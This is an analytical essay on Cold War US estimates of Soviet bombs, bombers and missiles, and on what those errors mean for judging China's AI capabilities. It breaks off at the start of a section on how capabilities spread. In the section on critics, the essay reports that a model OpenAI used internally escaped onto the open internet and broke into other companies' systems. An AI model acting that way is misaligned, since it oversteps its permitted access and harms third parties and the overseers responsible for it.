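# Where AI breaks the analogy with Cold War weapons intelligence

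## How Soviet weapons were estimated, and where the estimates failed

During the Cold War, the Soviet government barred foreigners from most of its territory and kept its military programmes secret. American intelligence agencies therefore had to estimate, from incomplete evidence, how many bombers and missiles the Soviet Union had, how well they worked and how many more it would build. Several times the agencies were badly wrong. They expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, then forecast fleets of bombers and missiles that never appeared. In the 1960s they instead underestimated the Soviet deployment of missiles to Cuba and the later growth of the Soviet missile force.

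American officials now want similar estimates of how capable China's artificial intelligence (AI) systems are and how soon they might match or pass American ones. People who write about that question often cite the Cold War errors as a warning. Whether the warning applies depends on how the agencies made their estimates and which part of the work went wrong.

### From evidence to forecast

American analysts worked in four steps. First, they detected that a weapons programme existed. Second, they counted the deployed weapons, meaning those that trained units held ready to use. Third, they inferred the weapons' performance, including range, accuracy, payload and reliability. Fourth, they projected how many weapons the Soviet Union would have in two to five years. The contents page of a CIA (1961) paper on Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) follows much the same order, from test-range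 activity through evidence of production and deployment to Soviet planning decisions and future force levels.

The first leads to a programme often came from people. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a volume of CIA histories and declassified documents, describes how émigrés, returning Germans and the occasional defector gave interviewers their first picture of Soviet missile work. Later evidence came from instruments. A US Air Force radar at Diyarbakir in Turkey followed flights from the Kapustin Yar test range, and other equipment picked up telemetry, the readings a missile radios back to its makers during flight. Early Soviet telemetry was apparently unencrypted, which is no longer true of most countries' missiles (National Security Archive, *Starting to Crack a Hard Target*, 2020). From 1956 the CIA also flew the U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory. On 5 August 1957 a U-2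 searching along a railway line in Kazakhstan photographed the new ICBM test site at Tyuratam, three weeks before Moscow announced a successful ICBM test.

Counting was harder, because someone had to see the weapons. In the mid-1950s, American air attachés did most of this work. They were officers at the Moscow embassy who watched air shows and photographed aircraft with long lenses from outside a factory. The U-2 took excellent pictures of the two main missile test centres but missed most of the places where the Soviets might have stationed missiles. Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, covered those places. Its first fully successful flight, in August 1960, produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, though at a much lower resolution.

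Smith's *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* names technical intelligence as the primary tool for estimating how Soviet weapons performed, because police states left so little room for spies and ordinary reconnaissance. CIA scientists used test flights to reconstruct a Soviet missile they had never seen. In August 1959 a panel of outside missile experts correctly estimated that the first Soviet ICBM, the SS-6, weighed about 500,000 pounds and had a 6,000-pound warhead, but they put its thrust at 750,000 pounds when it was actually one million. CIA interviews with East bloc scientists and technicians added detail that instruments could not. Those published by the National Security Archive (2018) include one with an eyewitness to a blast in late 1955 that analysts later recognised as the first Soviet test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb.

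Analysts had no sensor for the fourth step, because a missile that a government has yet to order can't be photographed. They reasoned instead from factory floor space, the rate at which American plants had learned to build faster, speeches, and what they thought Soviet leaders would want.

### How the agencies agreed on a figure

The results went to the president and his advisers in a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the formal joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies on one question. The Office of National Estimates, under the veteran analyst Sherman Kent, was responsible for producing it. The cover of the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a "special" NIE written at short notice, lists the participants as the CIA and the intelligence staffs of the State Department, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, the Joint Staff and the Atomic Energy Commission. Their representatives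 agreed to the text line by line. The FBI abstained because the subject was outside its jurisdiction. An agency that disagreed with a passage wrote a footnote saying that it did "not concur", and often gave its own figures.

The procedure made dissent visible to readers. It also gave the armed services much power over the numbers, because government directives at the time reserved most military analysis for them and limited the CIA largely to economics and science. The services were competing for money. The Air Force, which wanted bombers and missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles, and the Army and Navy gave the lowest. Bird and Bird, both retired CIA analysts, emphasize these budget motives in a CIA publication that reflects well on the agency. But the motives explain only why the agencies' estimates differed, and in the worst years all of the estimates were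 too high.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates had circulated a paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that forecasts of the first Soviet bomb became more precise but less accurate as analysts did more work. In October 1946 the office gave a range of 1950 to 1953. By December 1947 its analysts doubted there would be a bomb before 1953. In July 1948 the director of central intelligence, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Truman an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which gave mid-1953 as the most likely date and mid-1950 as only "remotely possible".

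The analysts believed that uranium supply limited how fast the Soviets could build a bomb. Prewar geological surveys had found no rich ore in the Soviet Union. The United States controlled nearly all the world's high-grade ore, which was at least half uranium, while Soviet ore often held 1 or 2 per cent. Export controls were also supposed to keep the Soviets from getting the necessary equipment. British intelligence forecast a bomb by January 1951, based on the same uranium shortage. Neither group knew that by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals.

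The CIA did receive evidence against the supposed shortage of uranium ore. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had started making exceptionally pure calcium, and by the middle of January it was shipping 30 tons a month. The whole United States produced three to five tons of calcium a year. The only use for that much calcium of that purity was to separate uranium metal from its ore, and the shipments implied that the Soviets could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June 1947 the analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But they trusted an old assumption about geology over new evidence from a well-placed source, and concluded that known Soviet ore could not support a project of that size and that the programme was probably going badly.

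Analysts also used the American timeline to estimate the Soviet one. If the Soviets had only a small pilot reactor in 1947, the reasoning went, they were where the Americans had been in December 1942, about three years from a bomb. This left out the head start that Soviet scientists had from captured German specialists, published American material, spies inside the wartime American project and the knowledge that a bomb would work. Even the analysts' worst case, in which the Soviet programme moved as fast as the American one, put the earliest possible date at January 1950, four months after the actual test.

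The United States learned of the explosion by sampling the air, as described by Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified records. On 3 September 1949 a weather plane on a routine flight from Japan to Alaska carried filters to trap radioactive dust. Technicians ran a Geiger counter over the filters and detected radioactivity. The detection system's previous 111 alerts had all had natural causes, so the Air Force sent out more flights, alerted the British, and had a contractor and the Los Alamos laboratory analyse the samples separately. The Navy found radioactive traces in rainwater. Weather Bureau analysts tracked the air masses back to an explosion in the last days of August, and the chemistry of the debris showed that the bomb had used plutonium. Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days earlier, the CIA's estimators had issued another paper giving mid-1953 as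 their estimate for the first Soviet bomb.

Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October that his agency had been off by only a few months, measuring from mid-1950, the earliest date in his estimates. The committee's chairman then read out the date the estimates had given as most probable. In terms of the four steps, the agencies had detected the programme early and knew where some of its German scientists lived, but they failed to project how soon it would produce a bomb. The error came from a single input that nobody had checked against the evidence from Bitterfeld. Air sampling could only confirm a test after it had happened.

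### The bomber gap

Six years later the agencies made the opposite mistake. The Soviet air force had shown a single new jet bomber, which Americans named the Bison, at the 1954 May Day parade. It looked like a match for the American B-52. In April 1955 attachés watching rehearsals for that year's parade saw as many as ten at once. *NSC Briefing* (1955), a briefing for the National Security Council now in the National Security Archive, said the programme was substantially more advanced than the agencies had estimated. They had not expected series production to begin until the third quarter of that year.

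At the Aviation Day display of 13 July 1955, the attachés counted ten Bisons, then nine, then another nine, according to a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that Bird and Bird reprint. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of the period, says these were apparently the same ten planes flying past in different formations. Kaplan notes that nobody has ever confirmed that theory, and that other analysts thought the Soviets had flown every Bison they owned. Air Force analysts doubled the number seen because they assumed that about half of the existing Bisons had been in the air, which was an unsafe assumption on either account.

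Analysts used this inflated count to project the size of the future fleet. All the Bisons came from a single Moscow factory, the Fili plant. Analysts worked out its floor space from German wartime photographs, assumed two shifts of workers, added a "learning curve" (the rate at which aircraft makers get faster with practice) and supposed that the Soviets would soon open a second plant. The projection also rested on a belief about what the Soviets wanted the bombers for. American targeting studies suggested that the Soviets would need some 500 intercontinental bombers to destroy the targets American analysts assumed they had in mind, and the calculation based on the factory also gave about 500.

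In the NIE of March 1956, the agencies credited the Soviet Union with about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, the latter a heavy turboprop bomber, and forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. They acknowledged that they lacked the intelligence to estimate the planned size of the force with satisfactory confidence. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. In the next NIE on strategic attack, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the agencies expected 135 heavy bombers of all types in mid-1960, compared with the 700 they had forecast for mid-1959.

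Two kinds of evidence brought the figure down. In July 1956 the first U-2 missions over the Soviet Union photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons, although the Air Force had claimed that almost 100 existed, according to a history of the flights on the C&E Museum's page *Metz, France*. Meanwhile a CIA economist, Edward Proctor, had his staff study the tail numbers in photographs of the planes. The Air Force's projection required the factory to build Bisons in batches of ten, but the tail numbers ran 10 to 14, then 20 to 24, then 30 to 34, and no one ever saw one ending in 5 to 9. The factory was therefore building them in batches of five, which halved the estimated production rate and meant that the plant was not working two shifts and the Soviets were not racing to build a huge bomber force.

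The bomber gap began with an inaccurate count of Soviet bombers, which led to an even less accurate projection. Good evidence on the count eventually corrected both, but it did not change the belief about Soviet purpose. Kaplan argues that when the bomber forecast proved wrong, Air Force Intelligence kept the figure of 500 and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

### The missile gap

The missile gap, feared from 1957 to 1961, was a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles that did not exist. The fear began after the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In the special estimate of December 1957, the agencies judged that the Soviets would have their first ten missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959, 100 one year later, and 500 "two or at most three years" after the first ten. At that point the agencies knew of four launches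 from Tyuratam, two of which had carried satellites, and the Joint Staff's intelligence chief doubted that a specific ICBM test programme had even begun. According to a footnote, the drafters chose 500 because they had "arbitrarily defined" a substantial force as 500 missiles, which lends some weight to Kaplan's charge. The CIA and the Air Force both accepted the number at this stage, but their agreement was not further evidence for it.

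Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the fear. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. The claim was false, but it matched what the agencies already expected and suited American politicians and officers who wanted larger defence budgets.

Evidence from the test range suggested a slower programme. The outside panel of missile experts had expected the total number of ICBM tests to reach 30 or 40 by the summer of 1959, but it reached only 25. In the next NIE on strategic attack, which they approved in February 1960, the agencies dropped the idea of a crash programme but still forecast 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. They assumed the output of one factory for the low end and two for the high end, though they had identified no deployment site outside the test range. The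 drafters wrote in the foreword that the critical feature of the estimate was their own judgement of what force the Soviet leaders were aiming for. They had based that judgement partly on a calculation of how many missiles it would take to knock out American bomber bases and missile sites. This was mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival reasons and plans as you would.

Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, two CIA analysts who wrote a classified history of the affair in the early 1970s, compared that forecast with the number of launchers that later analysis established. The table also includes figures from the September 1961 estimate, which ended the controversy.

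| Soviet ICBM launchers | Joint forecast, February 1960 | Air Force forecast, February 1960 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (as of September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

The disagreement grew worse through 1960. President Eisenhower had earlier stopped the U-2 flights for sixteen months, partly because of Soviet protests, and they ended for good after the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. An interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. Proctor's team asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles in the United States, and calculated that a Soviet force of 500 would need up to half a million construction workers. Nobody had seen any sign of construction on that scale.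 Large parts of the Soviet Union were still unphotographed, and the Air Force argued that the evidence must lie there. The NIE of August 1960 carried 36 dissenting footnotes and three rival forecasts for mid-1963: 200 missiles from the Army and Navy, 400 from the CIA, and 700 from the Air Force.

Corona satellite photographs broke the deadlock, with help from a spy. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his British and American handlers in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax, but in June the agencies still put the force at 50 to 100 launchers. That summer they admitted, in a document held by the Office of the Historian, that this was probably too high. By then satellites had photographed more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and many of the suspected sites turned out not to be missile sites. The agencies cut their estimate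 to between 10 and 25 launchers in the NIE of 21 September, the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50.

The SS-6 flew well but was a clumsy weapon. Its supercooled fuel could not stay in the missile for long, and it needed enormous support facilities. So in about 1958 Soviet leaders apparently decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller successor. American analysts did not know about this decision, and their strongest evidence, the continued testing of the SS-6, seemed to suggest a larger deployment.

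This was mainly an error of projection. The agencies had found the test site promptly and estimated the missile's performance closely. In an estimate from early 1960, published in the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, they had logged 25 long-range firings and considered the flight data good enough to gauge the programme's general progress. Their working figure for missiles already deployed at the start of that year was ten, too high by a few. Their forecast for eighteen months later was too high by at least 136. The June 1961 figure was for missiles supposedly in place at the time, but it too rested on an old projection, because so little territory had been photographed that analysts had nothing to count.

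The agencies' forecast for mid-1963 supports this reading. In the September 1961 estimate they predicted 75 to 125 launchers, and the true number was 91. They based the forecast on construction under way. For the high figure they assumed that eight complexes of eight launchers each were already under construction, four more were about to begin, and about 25 launchers were in service, for a total of 121. For the low figure they assumed six complexes of the same size under construction, two more to come and ten launchers in service, for a total of 74. A site took about 18 months or more to finish, so anything ready by mid-1963 had to be started soon, where a satellite could see it. The agencies declined to give any number beyond that date. By October 1963, in another estimate published by the Office of the Historian, they were listing launchers complex by complex, with 18 complexes in all and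 105 to 120 launchers in operation.

### What an AI model is

Estimating AI means estimating a file of numbers and the machines that run it. The models behind today's chatbots and software agents are programs whose behaviour depends on their weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers that are set in training and stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. To train a model, the developer starts with random weights and feeds it enormous quantities of text and computer code, cut into fragments called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the model can write, translate and program. The developer then trains it further by rewarding good answers and solved problems, until it is useful as an assistant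 or can carry out long tasks by itself.

Training or running a model takes processing power, known as compute. A common rule of thumb is that the main training run takes six arithmetical operations per weight per token, so a model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That means thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in a data centre, which is expensive and visible in much the way a factory is. The rule doesn't measure capability, because a developer with better methods or data can get a more capable model from the same number of operations.

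The second SS-6 missile cost nearly as much to build as the first, but a trained AI model costs almost nothing to copy. The weights of that 100-billion-weight model, at two bytes each, fill 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Each copy needs chips and electricity while it runs, so the number running at once depends on how much compute their owner can spare, and it can change within an hour.

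Developers and outside testers score and compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as solving mathematics problems or fixing bugs in real software. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, and it soon loses that label.

For an estimator, an AI model differs from a Soviet bomber or missile in five ways. Its capability is software, which can spread to a rival far faster than the ability to build rockets. Companies develop it for customers as well as governments. Much of the work is public, in published research and models that anyone can download. Some of its abilities appear only under the right test, so even its maker may not know its limits. Finally, there is no deployed force on airfields or launch pads for satellites to count. American analysts had already faced this last difficulty with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

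## Three views on whether the Cold War record is a guide to AI

Writers who compare AI with Cold War weapons disagree about how useful the comparison is. Some think the old lessons carry over, because the mistakes came from analysts and institutions, which will also estimate China's AI. Others think the comparison misleads, because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is general-purpose software built by companies. A third group spends less time on history. They think a government can assess a rival's AI if it builds the right tools, and they want the American government to build them.

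The three groups mostly write about different problems. Many critics of the comparison are asking how to control AI rather than how to estimate it, so a writer can reject the comparison for one purpose and rely on it for the other.

### The case that the lessons carry over

The missile gap grew out of guesses about Soviet intentions, made partly by armed services that were competing for money. Neither problem is specific to missiles. Analysts of Chinese AI also have to guess at a rival's intentions, and they also work among agencies with budgets to defend.

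They also report to politicians, who may prefer one answer. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* describes how talking up Sputnik and the Gaither Report, a secret 1957 report to Eisenhower on the Soviet threat, suited Democrats hoping to win the presidency in 1960. In October 1960, John F. Kennedy told a television audience that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. The intelligence agencies were then too divided to agree on a forecast.

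Some people take this history as a warning against exaggeration. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has spoken of a new "bomber-missile gap". *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2022, gives the longest version of the argument. It describes two occasions when American experts believed they were losing a race that the other side was not running. In the late 1950s they pressed for a rapid build-up of ICBMs when the United States was ahead by about ten to one. Before that, Albert Einstein, Leo Szilard and other scientists had pushed for an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany was building one. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme after his advisers told him a bomb would take three or four years.

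The article doesn't blame the scientists, who were right to go ahead given what they knew in 1942, but it does describe the harmful consequences of their not knowing more. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in 1944 and produced secrets for Soviet spies to steal. The missile build-up helped create a world in which a president has minutes to respond to warning of an attack.

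The article wrongly says that the 1961 NIE put the Soviet force at exactly four missiles, a claim it takes from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning at the research organisation RAND. The agencies' estimate that September was 10 to 25 launchers, and only later analysis established that there were four. The article also says officials should not have sidelined the Army and the Navy, which dissented from the higher forecasts. But those services' own forecasts were also too high, so listening to them would have reduced the error but not eliminated it.

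The article's main worry about AI comes from the engineer Missy Cummings, who thinks that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake. A rival could pretend to have a capability, and other countries would spend heavily to match something that may be unachievable. Khrushchev's boast about mass-producing ICBMs had much the same effect. A model that outsiders can run themselves is harder to fake, so the danger is greatest with systems that a government or company describes but does not release.

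In 2022, the article also dismissed the "frothier warnings" of an AI gap, because the United States and its allies led in semiconductors, influential research and talent. The American lead has lasted, but it is narrow. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, published by The Cipher Brief in 2026, cites assessments that China's openly available models are three to six months behind the best closed American ones. It also cites an estimate of closer to seven months from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

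In RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023), the engineer Christopher Mouton borrows a joke from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which American leaders facing nuclear annihilation worry that the Soviets have better mine shafts to shelter in. Mouton lists the "gaps" with China that Americans now fear, in AI, hypersonic missiles, microelectronics, cobalt and even "agility". He doesn't call any of them imaginary, but he complains that officials treat every shortfall as a threat to the nation's survival without asking which ones matter. His criticism is about how leaders respond to estimates. Even an accurate assessment of Chinese AI could set off a panic, and Mouton offers no evidence that the current assessments are too high.

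Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, applies the same history to a hypothetical in which the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people in all kinds of thinking. The danger is that people who believe a rival is close behind will take risks they would otherwise refuse. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven their work, and the project had accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that Western observers have tended to overestimate China's progress in AI. He proposes strictly separating the people who assess China from those who build AGI, since the builders would gain from exaggerated reports.

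The bomber gap supports that proposal, because the service that wanted bombers gave the highest count of Soviet bombers. But separation would not have prevented the missile gap, since the CIA, which was not buying missiles, also accepted the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles.

### The opposite warning, against surprise

The same record includes the Soviet atomic bomb, which was tested nearly four years before the date the CIA considered most probable. People who worry more about being surprised than about exaggerating a threat start from cases like this. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, cites Sputnik and the shock over the Chinese developer DeepSeek as signs that a country can misjudge how far its adversary has advanced. It adds that even after aircraft had collected debris from the Soviet bomb, some senior American officials refused to believe it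 existed until they saw further evidence.

Sputnik is a weaker example of an intelligence failure than many people think, because American analysts already knew about the launch site and the missile. The overcorrection that followed was the larger failure, and it is a reason for caution about using Sputnik to argue for higher estimates of Chinese AI.

A newer reason to fear surprise is that AI systems are taking over AI research. If they came to do nearly all of it, a developer's models might improve much faster than outsiders expected. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a commentary on a House hearing, singles out a question about this kind of strategic surprise from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a non-partisan American research organisation, warned in a 2026 report that an acceleration could come quickly and with limited warning. It noted that leaders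 of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main American developers, expected to automate AI research fully by 2028, but it found little evidence so far that partial automation was speeding up progress in general.

The record therefore contains errors in both directions, so it is of little help to an analyst who has to choose a number. It is more useful for showing the conditions under which the errors happened. The agencies corrected the missile gap error with satellite photographs rather than through reasoning. Once they had the photographs, they forecast the Soviet force quite accurately, even though their rivalries had not changed.

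Analysts sometimes went wrong even with better evidence, as when they explained away the calcium shipments from Bitterfeld. Still, the worst forecasts came when analysts had almost no evidence and relied on their assumptions about Soviet intentions. How far the old lessons apply to AI depends a good deal on how large the gaps in the evidence are.

### The case that the comparison misleads

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to make sure that nobody diverts material to weapons. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023), published by Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, argues against the idea. Countries cannot build a bomb without plutonium, highly enriched uranium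 or other special materials, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI may take supercomputers to train, but it is essentially software, designed for mass use in every part of society, and Afina and Lewis think it may be impossible to contain.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, concede one important likeness. Nuclear technology and AI both need scarce physical inputs, and the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the computing power that advanced AI requires. Otherwise, the paper finds mostly differences. Nuclear power stations can run without bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can use enrichment levels to help tell peaceful work from military work. AI has no similar dividing line, because a system that helps chemists make new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Moving reactors, centrifuges and nuclear scientists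 across a border attracts attention, while a model that its developer has released for download can spread almost anywhere. Companies also do most AI development. In 2023 they built 51 notable models, and governments built two.

Klyman and Piliero also say, without much explanation, that the advantages of AI do not plateau. They presumably mean that a state already able to destroy its enemy gains little from one more warhead but can keep gaining from better AI.

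AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives the clearest account of how AI and nuclear weapons differ in strategic value. A country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and having even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat it. As evidence, the article cites the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, which followed decades of worry about whether Iran would get nuclear weapons. The value of aircraft carriers, combustion engines and electricity depended instead on how good they were and how well a country used them, and the same is true of AI.

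The article allows one exception, superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. It might give its creator a lasting lead, and getting there first would then matter as it did with the bomb, though the article calls the idea ambiguous and unproven. ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview with the political scientist Michael Horowitz, raises the possibility that capabilities will keep growing without a clear moment when AGI arrives. It also distinguishes inventing AI from using it, since American companies could make every breakthrough and China, arriving later, could still apply them faster.

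A National Intelligence Estimate on when China will catch up in AI would be hard to write because the question has many answers. China may be ahead in one skill, months behind in another and further behind in using either. When analysts estimated when the Soviet Union would explode an atomic bomb, the answer was a single date, and everyone could see afterwards who had been wrong.

Even a true threshold might be hard to detect. The Modern War Institute essay expects nothing like the air sampling of 1949 to reveal when someone first deploys a superintelligence. Neither side would be certain it had happened, and recognition would probably be slow and disputed. Anyone hoping to deter a rival from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage needs better warning. The comparison slightly overstates the difference between the two cases, though, because air sampling gave no advance warning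 either.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, go further than the other critics. Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, they call the parallels between AI and nuclear proliferation largely unfounded, partly because AI "is not itself a weapon" but a way to support decisions or automate tasks. They also think military AI has depended more on perceptions of success than on proven results.

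Events have weakened that description. According to IFP, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model marked a significant jump in the ability of frontier models to carry out cyber operations. A model that OpenAI was using internally got onto the open internet and broke into other companies' systems. A model that can do this can be used as a weapon, even if most of its uses have nothing to do with war.

### Two analogies

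People who compare AI with nuclear weapons may mean that the technologies are similar in how much damage they can do, who can obtain them and whether treaties could restrain them. They may instead mean that the analyst's job is similar, because judging China's AI, like judging the Soviet arsenal, means giving leaders a number and a date based on incomplete evidence about a secretive rival. Analysts could misjudge AI in the way they misjudged Soviet bombers even if AI is nothing like a bomb.

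Most of the critics' arguments are about the technology. Afina and Lewis, Klyman and Piliero, and the AI Frontiers article all argue that rules designed for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. They may well be right, but their arguments apply differently to intelligence estimates.

Inspectors find traces of nuclear materials in countries that give them access. American analysts of the Soviet bomb had no such access, and an analyst shut out of a Chinese data centre is in a position much closer to theirs than to an IAEA inspector's.

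The AI Frontiers article argues that no ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but smugglers have taken them to China in large numbers, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can partly make up for having fewer chips. This is a reason to doubt that export controls will stop China. An analyst who assumes that China can't make progress without the best chips also risks repeating the mistake of the analysts who thought a uranium shortage would hold the Soviets back.

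The critics' point about thresholds fits the first Soviet bomb but not the whole Cold War record. After 1949 nobody doubted that the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, and the agencies argued about how many bombers and missiles could deliver them. Ten ICBMs were a very different threat from 500. AI capability also grows by degrees, so in this respect it is more like the missile gap than the bomb. But everyone accepted the launcher as a unit, and AI has no equally good one, since a model's score depends on which benchmark the tester chooses.

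The Modern War Institute essay calls the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons imperfect but still draws on the Cold War intelligence record. Its list of ways AI differs from the bomb includes the point that Sputnik shows how difficult it is to gauge an adversary's progress. These positions are consistent because Sputnik is evidence about the people who were watching the Soviet Union, and it would still be evidence about them if the Soviets had been building something else.

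Some of the critics' facts do weaken the comparison between assessing Soviet missiles and assessing Chinese AI. Soviet missile designers worked for the state, in secret, on products with one purpose. A Chinese AI company sells to the public and may publish its work, so its rivals can learn things that an attaché in Moscow could not have learned about missiles. Its software may also have military uses that don't appear in any military budget. And an inventory of AI systems is of little use when the owner can make another copy in minutes. Analysts are as likely as before to make the old errors of judgement, but these facts change what evidence they can get and how long it stays true.

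### The case for new instruments

People who want new ways of assessing AI start from that change in the evidence. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, asked Congress in June 2025 to pay for more government testing of AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. He also asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, especially the intelligence agencies. Anthropic would benefit from both. The Air Force's interest in missiles did not make all its evidence wrong, but readers of its estimates needed to know about that interest. The same is true for readers of testimony from AI companies.

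Two months earlier, Tim Fist (2025), IFP's director of emerging technology policy, had testified at a House hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". IFP's 2026 report has a longer list of proposals. CAISI would get at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, some of them placed inside the leading American AI companies, and would organise a group of outside testers. The NSA, the CIA and the FBI would collect intelligence on Chinese regulators, laboratory executives, senior researchers, the laboratories' computer systems and the semiconductor companies. The agencies would also develop their own means of monitoring compute.

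Much of this is ordinary spying on a new target, but the more unusual proposals concern how the agencies would organise the work. IFP wants the people who run human sources, intercept communications and catch foreign spies to sit together when they work on Chinese technology, with common leadership and shared computer systems. Analysts in all the relevant agencies would see the raw reports. More people could then check a number before it reached the president than in the 1950s, when the armed services' hold on military analysis limited such checks.

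IFP also wants the agencies to hire AI specialists from private companies to help them understand what they collect. The Cold War agencies had some success consulting outside missile experts and American contractors. Similarly, a researcher who has trained a large model could probably judge whether a Chinese company's account of its work is believable.

Other evidence can be gathered without spies. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests using electricity grid data to track how much power Chinese data centres use, monitoring how many chips smugglers bring in, and keeping lists of the most important companies and researchers. Published work can also answer some questions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, has measured China's share of influential AI research and how many Chinese science graduates stay in the United States.

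IFP's own report points to a weakness in these proposals. Companies hold much of the crucial information about AI research, and outsiders have trouble following progress even in the United States. Anthropic's tests suggested that capabilities had begun to improve faster with its Mythos models, but as of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration. If an American company and an American research group can disagree about how fast American AI is improving, a government testing office is unlikely to settle the question for Chinese AI, where it would have less access.

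New instruments would also improve some parts of an estimate more than others. A test of a Chinese model shows what the model did that day, but not what the company will train next year. A source close to a laboratory's leadership might know the plan, but plans change, and outsiders may see no sign of the change. Tests of the SS-6, for example, continued after Soviet leaders had apparently decided to deploy only a few.

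### Five questions of fact

Which of these positions is most convincing depends largely on five questions.

1. **How long does a lead last?** The Cipher Brief regards a lead of a few months as meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to adopt new technology. If that is right, a small error about who is ahead does little harm. It could do a great deal of harm if automated research allowed the leader to pull away quickly.

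2. **What do the companies know that governments don't, and do they have reasons to shade it?** Developers may come to play the part that the Air Force played in the 1950s, as the best-informed party and also the one with the most to sell. In that case the old warnings about interested estimates apply almost unchanged. Competitors and customers could also keep the companies honest, in a way that nobody outside the government could do with the Air Force.

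3. **How much of China's best work is in the open?** American analysts never got to take apart an SS-6. They can download a Chinese model and run it, which would make a large part of the old guesswork unnecessary. But a company may publish one model and keep a better one for itself, and an analyst who looked only at the published model would then underestimate the company.

4. **Can testers find the most that a model can do?** The case for government testing assumes that they can, or at least that they can come close. If a model's makers do not know its limits, then even a well-placed spy in the laboratory could report accurately what everyone there believed and still be wrong.

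5. **Is there anything to count?** Chips, power supplies and data centres are the obvious candidates, and satellites can see some of them. They are a good guide only if capability follows computing power fairly closely. When better methods can make up for fewer chips, an analyst who only counts chips will miss some of the progress.

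## How fast AI capabilities spread to rivals

The Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb, while Chinese developers usually match the best American AI models within a year of their release. If capability spreads that fast, a Cold War-style estimate could be out of date before the intelligence agencies agreed on its text.

A rival can copy a model's weights, train on its outputs, read about the methods behind it or hire people who worked on it. Each of these gives the rival something different, and how serious the spread is depends on what the rival gets.

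### What each route transfers

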